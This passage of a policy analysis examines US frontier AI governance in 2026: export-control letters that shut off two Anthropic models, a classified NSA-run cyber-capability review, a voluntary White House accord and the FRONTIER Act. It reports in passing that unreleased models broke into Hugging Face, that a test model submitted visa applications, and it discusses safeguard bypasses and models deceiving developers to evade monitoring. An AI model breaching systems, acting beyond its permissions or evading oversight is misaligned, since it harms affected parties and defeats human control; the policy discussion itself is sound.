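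Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House passed in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls. The bill would seem unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. This argument is reasonable politically but probably weak legally. The textile company in *Changji Esquel* made a similar argument based on a pending human rights bill, and the court replied that an unenacted bill cannot create a clear legal command.

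On an ordinary reading of the regulations, the critics have the better case about access. In court, however, they would have had to show that Lutnick violated a specific command in the statute. Arguments about the meaning of "release" or about old advisory opinions would not obviously show that. The mismatch between a worldwide ban and a regulation about particular countries would not obviously show it either, given the court's doubts about claims based on an agency's own rules.

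Section 4817 supports a stronger objection. The Secretary's power there covers technology identified through an interagency process that must include public comment. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the required process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The government could reply that BIS invited comments in November 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. But that request was very general, and BIS appears never to have followed it with a finding about models like these.

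Section 4817 also forbids the Secretary to use this power on anything that section 1702(b) of the same title protects, which includes "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this protection as limiting sanctions law but not the export regulations, but it also limits the emerging-technology power that Lutnick cited. Whether an AI model or its answers count as informational material is an open question. The government could still have relied on the military intelligence ground, which does not depend on section 4817.

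No court ruled on whether the directive was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company argued the directive exceeded the export control act. Legion dropped the case once the models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A control that lasts 18 days will usually end before a judge can rule on it.

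### Speed against a published criterion

The government's case is that it could act quickly. Anthropic released the models on a Tuesday, and by Friday night nobody outside the company could use them. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks described, even an interim final rule might have come too late, because BIS would have had to define a class of models first. Commerce also lifted the control quickly. Its spokesman Benno Kass told Semafor that officials had "worked diligently" to settle the matter in two weeks.

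Acting quickly worked here because Anthropic kept the weights on machines it controlled and could turn the models off. The same letter would have achieved little against a developer that had already published its weights, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

Critics objected more to the absence of any standard than to the speed. The four members of Congress asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested them the same way, and what Anthropic had to do to get the control lifted. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the government's "least answerable instrument" and noted that, only ten days before the letter, the White House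 had chosen a voluntary framework for reviewing new models.

BIS has often used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters usually name specific customers and often come before a public rule. An exporter that receives one loses a few sales, whereas Anthropic lost every user of its two best models, and no public rule on access to models followed.

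Without a criterion, it was also hard to rule out that the administration was acting on a grudge. It was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials may have acted only on the security evidence, but that would have been much easier to believe if they had published a test that every developer had to meet.

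Kessler saw an advantage in the uncertainty. He told the House committee that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to use if companies stayed out of the voluntary review. The episode probably made other developers more cautious. On the day Lutnick loosened the control on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners, at the government's request. But the threat could also make companies less willing to share bad test results with CAISI if they think the results might lead to a licence requirement.

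### What other developers could learn

| Commerce's action | How other developers learned of it | Where the line was | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Federal Register | Closed weights trained with 10^26 operations, or higher if a stronger open model existed | Anyone exporting such weights |
| Announcement of May 2025 | Press release | The same on paper, but BIS would not enforce it | Nobody in practice |
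| Letter of 12 June 2026 | A copy that Bloomberg published four days later | Two named models | Anthropic |
| Letter of 26 June 2026 | Extracts in the press | The same models, except Mythos 5 for approved partners | Anthropic |
| Letter of 30 June 2026 | Press reports and Lutnick's post on X | No licence while Anthropic kept its commitments | Anthropic |

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a developer could calculate before training whether its model would need a licence. The calculation revealed little about how dangerous the model would be, but any company could do it, and companies that disagreed with the threshold could write to BIS.

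A developer reading the June letters could not do anything similar. It might guess that strong hacking abilities and a reported bypass would attract attention, but those facts alone do not explain why Commerce chose these two models, since by Anthropic's account several others still on sale could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable 5 do. Anthropic wrote that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a bypass. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one that scores a bypass on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

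Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could act quickly and still set a public standard by using 0Y521, a temporary control category for items that seem to need a licence but are not yet on the control list. In January 2020, BIS used this category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. It published the control as an interim final rule, which took effect at once and described the software by its technical features, so every company could check its own products. BIS could have published a similar control for AI models in June 2026, but it would have needed a measurable description of the models it was worried about. It could have used training compute, but the complaint about Fable 5 concerned weak safeguards, which a compute threshold does not measure.

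## Setting a threshold by classified test and voluntary agreement

Ten days before Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an order that called for a common test of how well AI models can hack. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made the test classified and developers' participation voluntary. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the test. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. Homeland Security was to act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

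### How the review works

Section 3 lays out the following steps.

1. The three departments build a classified process for measuring "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models".
2. The director of the NSA sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the threshold.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
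5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

A model that is good at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders, so early access gives the partners time to repair their systems before attackers can use the model. The order also directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

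The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Under the order, a developer that planned to release a model to its partners on 1 October could give officials access on 1 September or on 29 September. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This bar covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give to departments. Lutnick based his June letters on export control law, so the bar did not apply to them.

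The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if officials have too little time to find the danger. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems could attract hackers. Developers that take part may face probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results.

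### Commerce becomes an adviser

In 2023 the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to decide which models counted, with advice from the defence and intelligence agencies. The 2026 order roughly reverses these roles. The three departments only have to consult Commerce, through the director of NIST, when they design the test and the framework for reviews. The NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA about the threshold, but the order does not name Commerce or NIST at that point.

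| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Secretary of Commerce | Director of the NSA |
| What it measures | Training compute, and the speed of clusters | Ability to carry out cyber operations |
| Whether developers can see it | Yes | Only if the government shares it |
| Earliest point at which it applies | Before training | When there is a model to test |
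| Whether developers must take part | Yes, once BIS demanded reports | No |
| Whether it covers computing clusters | Yes | No |

A capability test solves one of the main problems with a compute threshold, because it can identify a small model that hacks as well as a much larger one. But the order's test covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not meet the order's threshold. It would have met the 2023 order's definition, although it might have fallen below that order's compute threshold.

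A practical argument for giving the job to the NSA is that a realistic test of hacking ability may use classified knowledge of software flaws and attack methods, whereas Lutnick's 2025 instructions limited CAISI's security evaluations to unclassified work. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put frontier AI under civilian oversight, takes the opposite view, saying that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The two positions could be combined if the NSA ran the test and a civilian agency published the criteria and handled complaints.

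### A framework that companies could read but not copy

The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

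Officials showed the framework to companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). They could not scan or photograph the document, so the companies that were supposed to follow it had to rely largely on memory (Axios, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

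Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the briefings. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), these people describe a covered frontier model as one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One person told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

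This definition is much looser than the order seemed to promise. The order calls for a measured threshold, and it is unclear how a test score fits with such a general description. The term "state-of-the-art" also makes the standard change as models improve. Suppose the best model in June can break into a well-defended company network, and a competitor's model can do the same a year later. The competitor's model may no longer be state of the art by then, even though it is just as useful to a hacker.

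During a review, the developer would hold the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testing a near-final model makes the results more relevant, because late changes to training or safeguards can alter what the model will do. However, it leaves less time to fix a serious problem and does not address dangers that arise during development.

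The previous month, unreleased OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which showed that such dangers were real. The framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios. BIS's 2024 rule would not have required public reports either, but companies would have had to tell the government about large training runs months before they had a model to submit.

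The framework also excludes open models. Officials could test an open model in the same way as a closed one, while it is still on the developer's machines before release. Testing would arguably matter more for open models, because the developer cannot recall the weights after release. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. An extension would probably do little about the strongest Chinese open models. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that".

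American developers do seem to care. Forlini notes that OpenAI worked closely with the government before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model the same month. Both companies cooperated before the framework existed and soon after Commerce had forced Anthropic to shut off two models, so it is hard to tell how much of their cooperation was voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. That goes further than the evidence, because a developer can still legally release a model without a review, though companies may not want to risk it after Commerce's action against Anthropic in June.

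On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump, copying Lutnick, to ask him to release the framework. The signatories included groups that rarely agree about regulation, such as the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They argued that Congress needed to see the framework while working on AI legislation, and that sharing it only with the largest companies disadvantaged smaller and open-source developers.

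The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News (2026). No public version appears to have followed by early December.

### What secrecy protects

The White House has given little public explanation for keeping the framework private and did not answer Semafor's request for its reasons. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, but it is much stronger for the test questions than for the rest of the framework.

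As with Scale AI's DualChem benchmark, keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them. A hacking test also needs protection because it might contain unpatched flaws or methods that the NSA itself uses. Publishing it would give attackers worked exercises and a list of the abilities that American officials consider most dangerous.

A secret threshold is supposed to prevent a different kind of cheating. If a developer knew that a model becomes covered when it solves 70 of 100 tasks, it could adjust its model to solve only 69, and users might later find a way to restore the missing ability. Developers have little reason to do this when the review is voluntary, because they can avoid it by not submitting the model. It would be a serious concern if the review were compulsory.

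Because the test under the 2026 order is classified, a developer that wants to cooperate has to ask the government about each model and can't check the answer. Under the 2023 order, a company could find out whether it had to report by multiplying a few numbers from its training plan. If the NSA designated one company's model and not a competitor's similar one, neither company could tell whether the agency had applied the same standard to both. The 2026 order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

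The argument for secrecy is weakest for the procedure. Publishing who reviews a model, how officials protect it, how long they may keep it and how an organisation becomes a trusted partner would not help anyone pass or fail a hacking test. The coalition accepts in its letter that the government may have good reasons to withhold some portions of the framework, but asks for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected more bluntly to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

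The government could also describe the threshold publicly without revealing the test. For example, it could announce that a model is covered if it can take over a defended corporate network without human help, but keep the details of the practice network classified. Developers could then run their own tests and make a reasonable guess about whether to come forward.

### One agency as author and examiner

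The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a separate criticism, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. This criticism would still apply if the threshold were public. The order's wording is slightly less clear. It gives the director the "determination" of the threshold, but refers only to developers engaging "the Federal Government" about particular models. Because it names nobody else to decide which models meet the threshold, the Federation's reading is the natural one.

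The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from its federally funded research and development centres, which are usually run by universities or nonprofits. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. They have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and experience in testing software, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this to FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for federal use, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorise it.

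This would be a good way to catch technical errors, such as a test that underestimates a model because the testers gave it poor tools. It would do less about the concentration of power, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The assessors would therefore be independent of the developers but not of the government. An assessor would also need some of the 30 days. The Federation accepts that its proposal takes time and money but considers this manageable.

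Its other proposal would give Commerce a larger role. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on the function an organisation performs. No public criteria exist now, so a water company or a regional bank cannot tell whether it qualifies for early access to a model that might find flaws in its systems. NIST is well suited to write them because it already publishes security criteria for many kinds of organisations and would not need to reveal anything about the benchmark.

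### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies announced another voluntary arrangement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House accord. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. The accord applies to the companies that signed it, so it needs no technical threshold and avoids the difficulties of measuring models. But a company that didn't sign, such as Microsoft or Amazon, has no commitments under it, however powerful its models are.

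The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) summarises the four commitments as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives more detail. Each company is to:

- adopt controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend);
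- give its oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems;
- let outsiders evaluate its controls;
- have an independent committee of its board review internal reports on progress.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters it was "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

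The administration put a task force called the Super Intelligence Force in charge of AI policy. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the choice of the group's leaders on 4 October. None of them comes from the Department of Commerce. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the chair. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence.

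The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force also asked the president's science advisers to report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account that Stan (2026) cites from Bloomberg in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

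Michael's assignment comes closest to the 2023 reporting duty. He is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards). After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders had already told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents. Companies should use the system to report incidents that have already happened, whereas BIS's proposal mainly covered what they were planning, training and testing.

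If a company refused to report, the government would need a statute to compel it. Commerce could still become involved, because the most likely statute is Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already used on AI developers.

### Who writes the standards, and what happens if a company is late

The September accord had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and they agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, taken from a White House statement.

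| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

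The companies will apparently write the standards themselves. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as promising "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The report mentions no outside author or common text for these standards. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which leaves each company to decide what counts as unexpected.

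The six companies could therefore have six different minimums. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own standard, but that reveals little if the standard is easy to meet. The schedule makes auditing harder, because companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The board committees face a similar problem, since they may meet to review compliance on the day the standards are due.

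Commerce appears to have no formal role in this. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run the working group on the accord, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, attended the December meeting. NIST could supply a common standard, and it has relevant drafts on misuse, benchmark tests and AI agents. But NIST took 18 months to finish its general guide to AI risk, and the companies have less than two months. More realistically, the companies could start with their own standards in January, and NIST could later compare them and draft a shared version.

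The pledges remain voluntary, and nobody has announced a penalty for missing a date. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the five commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or give them to the government. BIS's 2024 rule would have required companies to report red-team results and penalised those that refused.

The task force could still publicly criticise a company that missed its deadline, and officials could be less accommodating the next time the company wanted something from them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned would risk legal action. Missing a deadline and admitting it would probably not count as deception.

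The accord's clearest advantage is speed. If the companies keep to the dates, all six will have outside auditors 93 days after signing. BIS had longer than that between the end of its comment period and the revocation of the 2023 order, and it did not publish a final rule. The auditors may also see more of a company's work than BIS could have learned from written answers. How much the government learns will depend on what the companies choose to pass on.

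## Writing the standard into a statute

Congress could replace voluntary pledges with legal duties that a president could not revoke. The most detailed attempt is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, Congress would set the threshold and leave the details to the Department of Commerce.

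LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The House sent the bill to its energy and science committees, and neither had acted on it by 9 September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote that month. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing models. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

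### What counts as a frontier model

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 2023 order's threshold, defining a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must learn from broad data, produce general outputs and adapt to many tasks. The bill has no lower threshold for biological models, and most models trained only on DNA or protein sequences would probably fail the "broad data" test.

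Under the bill, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a company could not stay below the threshold by counting only its pre-training.

The bill is less clear about companies that build on someone else's work. Suppose a small company downloads an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. The result is a frontier model, because the original training run counts, but lawyers could argue over whether the small company has "trained" one. The answer matters because the bill's basic duties apply regardless of a company's revenue.

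The bill also leaves open whether to count synthetic data, distillation or discarded runs, and it gives Commerce no express power to write a counting method. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the bill's rulemaking authority as "narrow". Commerce could still publish guidance on counting, but after *Loper Bright* a court would not have to accept it.

The bill does not cover computing clusters. It sets no threshold for chips, computing speed or data centres, and its registration form has no questions about them. A company could own a data centre ten times the size of the 2023 cluster threshold and have nothing to report unless it trained a frontier model itself. The government would also learn about models later than under the 2023 order. That order covered companies that were only planning a large training run, while the bill covers developers once they have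 started one, and their main report is due when they release the model.

### Duties that grow with the developer

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
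| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Give a licensed verifier continuing access to its records, staff and systems |

The revenue and spending tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. Each developer also has the duties in the rows above its own. Testing both spending and revenue is better than testing revenue alone. But a developer must meet both thresholds, so a startup that had spent $10 billion and earned $40 million would have only the basic duties.

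Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon in a way not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

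A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. These incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified if the models were above the threshold, because the duty also covers models that a company uses only internally. However, the bill does not define "loss of control".

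To register, a large developer must file its name, addresses, main owners and contacts each year and pay a fee. It may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current filing. This requirement differs from a licence because the bill gives Commerce no power to reject a complete filing.

Most violations of these duties could cost up to $1 million each, and each day counts as a separate violation. The maximum for refusing a survey under the Defense Production Act is $10,000.

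### Three sets of rules in 180 days

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint. Within 180 days of enactment, this official would have to issue rules on:

- the minimum contents of developers' safety frameworks;
- the licensing and oversight of the organisations that verify very large developers;
- which changes to a model or framework are big enough to require a new disclosure.

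The rules must go through notice and comment, which can take seven months on top of the drafting. The Under Secretary could meet the deadline only if the White House reviews went unusually fast.

If Commerce missed the deadline, large developers would still have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment, even if Commerce had not said what the frameworks must contain. But very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after Commerce licensed the first one with room for a client, so slow licensing would postpone the bill's strictest duty indefinitely.

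The verifiers would also find it hard to judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about how much economic benefit justifies a small chance of mass death. The rules could specify what evidence to consider, but they could not make this a purely technical question.

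### Errors in the introduced text

The bill numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but refers to them elsewhere by letter. Its definition of a frontier developer relies on the computing threshold in "subsection (l)", which does not exist. The threshold is in definition 12, and L is the twelfth letter. The other letters match in the same way, so a drafter probably changed the list from letters to numbers without updating the references. A court would almost certainly read "subsection (l)" as definition 12.

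Other errors could cause more trouble:

- **Missing penalty.** The penalties for very large developers apply to subsection (k) of section 5, which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, but not to subsection (l), which requires developers to keep records. A company that destroyed its assessment records might escape a fine, though the Attorney General could still seek a court order.
- **Contradictory access.** One clause gives the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything a developer redacts for publication. Another gives the Under Secretary only the redacted version of the yearly audit.
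- **Duplicate lawsuits.** A clause meant to stop states from suing while a federal case is under way refers to the provision on state lawsuits instead of the one on federal lawsuits.
- **Wrong sections.** When setting thresholds, the Under Secretary must consider the companies subject to "sections 5 and 6". Section 6 only explains that duties accumulate, so the drafters probably meant sections 4 and 5.

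The least obvious error is in the definition of a frontier model. The compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification". The bill defines that last term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, which uses no training compute. California's SB 53 has almost the same sentence but refers to "material modifications", which it does not define as changes in deployment. The House drafters seem to have replaced an ordinary phrase with one that has a special meaning in their own bill.

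### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to frontier developers of any size. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The procedure has five steps.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
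2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts no more than 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
4. While the provisional order is in effect, the Secretary can replace it with a final order, supported by written findings. The final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on new findings.
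5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

Violating an order could cost $10 million per day, and a wilful violation could also mean ten years in prison. Unless it provided otherwise, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs. The bill's restrictions can therefore reach distilled models, even though distillation does not affect which models count as above 10^26.

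This procedure would have improved on Commerce's June 2026 letters to Anthropic by requiring the Secretary to describe the danger, state what would end the restriction and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. But the Secretary would only have to publish final orders, and courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one followed. A provisional order as short as the 18-day restriction on Anthropic's models could again end without publication or a court ruling.

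The bill also makes this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would not necessarily prevent another letter like the one of 12 June. That letter relied on export control law and mentioned foreign military intelligence, which a future Secretary could argue are different grounds.

Developers would get only limited help in predicting an order. Commerce must apply the Secretary's methods for assessing such risks before making its findings, but only if the Secretary has published any. Requiring Commerce to publish methods before issuing a final order would give developers something to test against, while still allowing a provisional order in an emergency.

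### An office without a budget

Critics object that the bill gives a great deal of work to an office it does little to set up. It defines the Under Secretary in one sentence, but no section establishes the office, authorises money for it or helps it hire technical staff. The registration fees may cover only the cost of registration, not the cost of reviewing incidents or licensing verifiers. Unlike other under secretaries of Commerce, this one would not need Senate confirmation.

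The sponsors' earlier draft was much more specific. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, CAISI would have done most of this work. The draft would have:

- established CAISI by statute and required the Secretary to appoint its director within three months;
- authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times its current funding;
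- let it charge large developers and verifiers for the cost of overseeing them;
- let the Secretary pay technical experts as much as the vice president earns.

Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, and the provisions on CAISI would have expired after three years. The draft also barred governments from regulating companies based on information those companies had shared with CAISI. That would have encouraged companies to share test results, but it is hard to reconcile with CAISI's new job of referring problems found in audits to the Attorney General.

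The July bill is stronger than the draft in other respects. It cuts the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours, and it drops the draft's exemption for developers with annual revenue of $50 million or less, however large their models. But it also removes the draft's protection for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises this omission because the bill lets any member of the public, including a developer's employees, report an incident, but does not protect those employees from being fired for it.

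The sponsors may have left CAISI out because Obernolte's separate bill, H.R. 9363, would already put the office into law. The House Science Committee advanced that bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026) calls the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If Congress passed both bills as written, Commerce would have a testing centre in one office and a regulator in another, with nothing in the FRONTIER Act to connect them.

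The criticism is fair, but the fault it identifies is the easiest to fix. CAISI has had trouble keeping a director, so giving the work to a new office is not obviously a mistake. But a new office would start without CAISI's staff, testing methods or agreements with developers, and it would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. Congress could at least let the Under Secretary use CAISI's staff and charge fees for all of the work.

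### Other federal proposals

Some members of Congress would give the job to an agency other than the Department of Commerce. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill's definition also uses 10^26 operations, and the Secretary of Energy could propose a new one, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would instead have the Federal Trade Commission write transparency requirements after consulting NIST and the Secretary of Commerce.

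Senators were also negotiating a broader bill in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Later that month Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill before Congress, and that the company promised to rewrite its bill's wording on state laws.

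| Proposal | Who would set or apply the standard | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill (S. 2938) | Congress sets 10^26; the Department of Energy evaluates models | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) | The Federal Trade Commission, advised by NIST and Commerce | Introduced in the House, 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The federal government could block unsafe models | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
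| Cantwell's framework | The federal government would have a role in testing | Principles published, 7 October 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators need no licence; the government must persuade a court before blocking a model | Under revision, October 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ most on when the government must justify stopping a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model and defend the decision later, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court first. Anthropic's draft would better protect developers against a repeat of June 2026, but it could be too slow if a model were already causing harm.

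### Whose definition would apply

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also set their compute thresholds at 10^26 operations, so a national definition would not change them for now.

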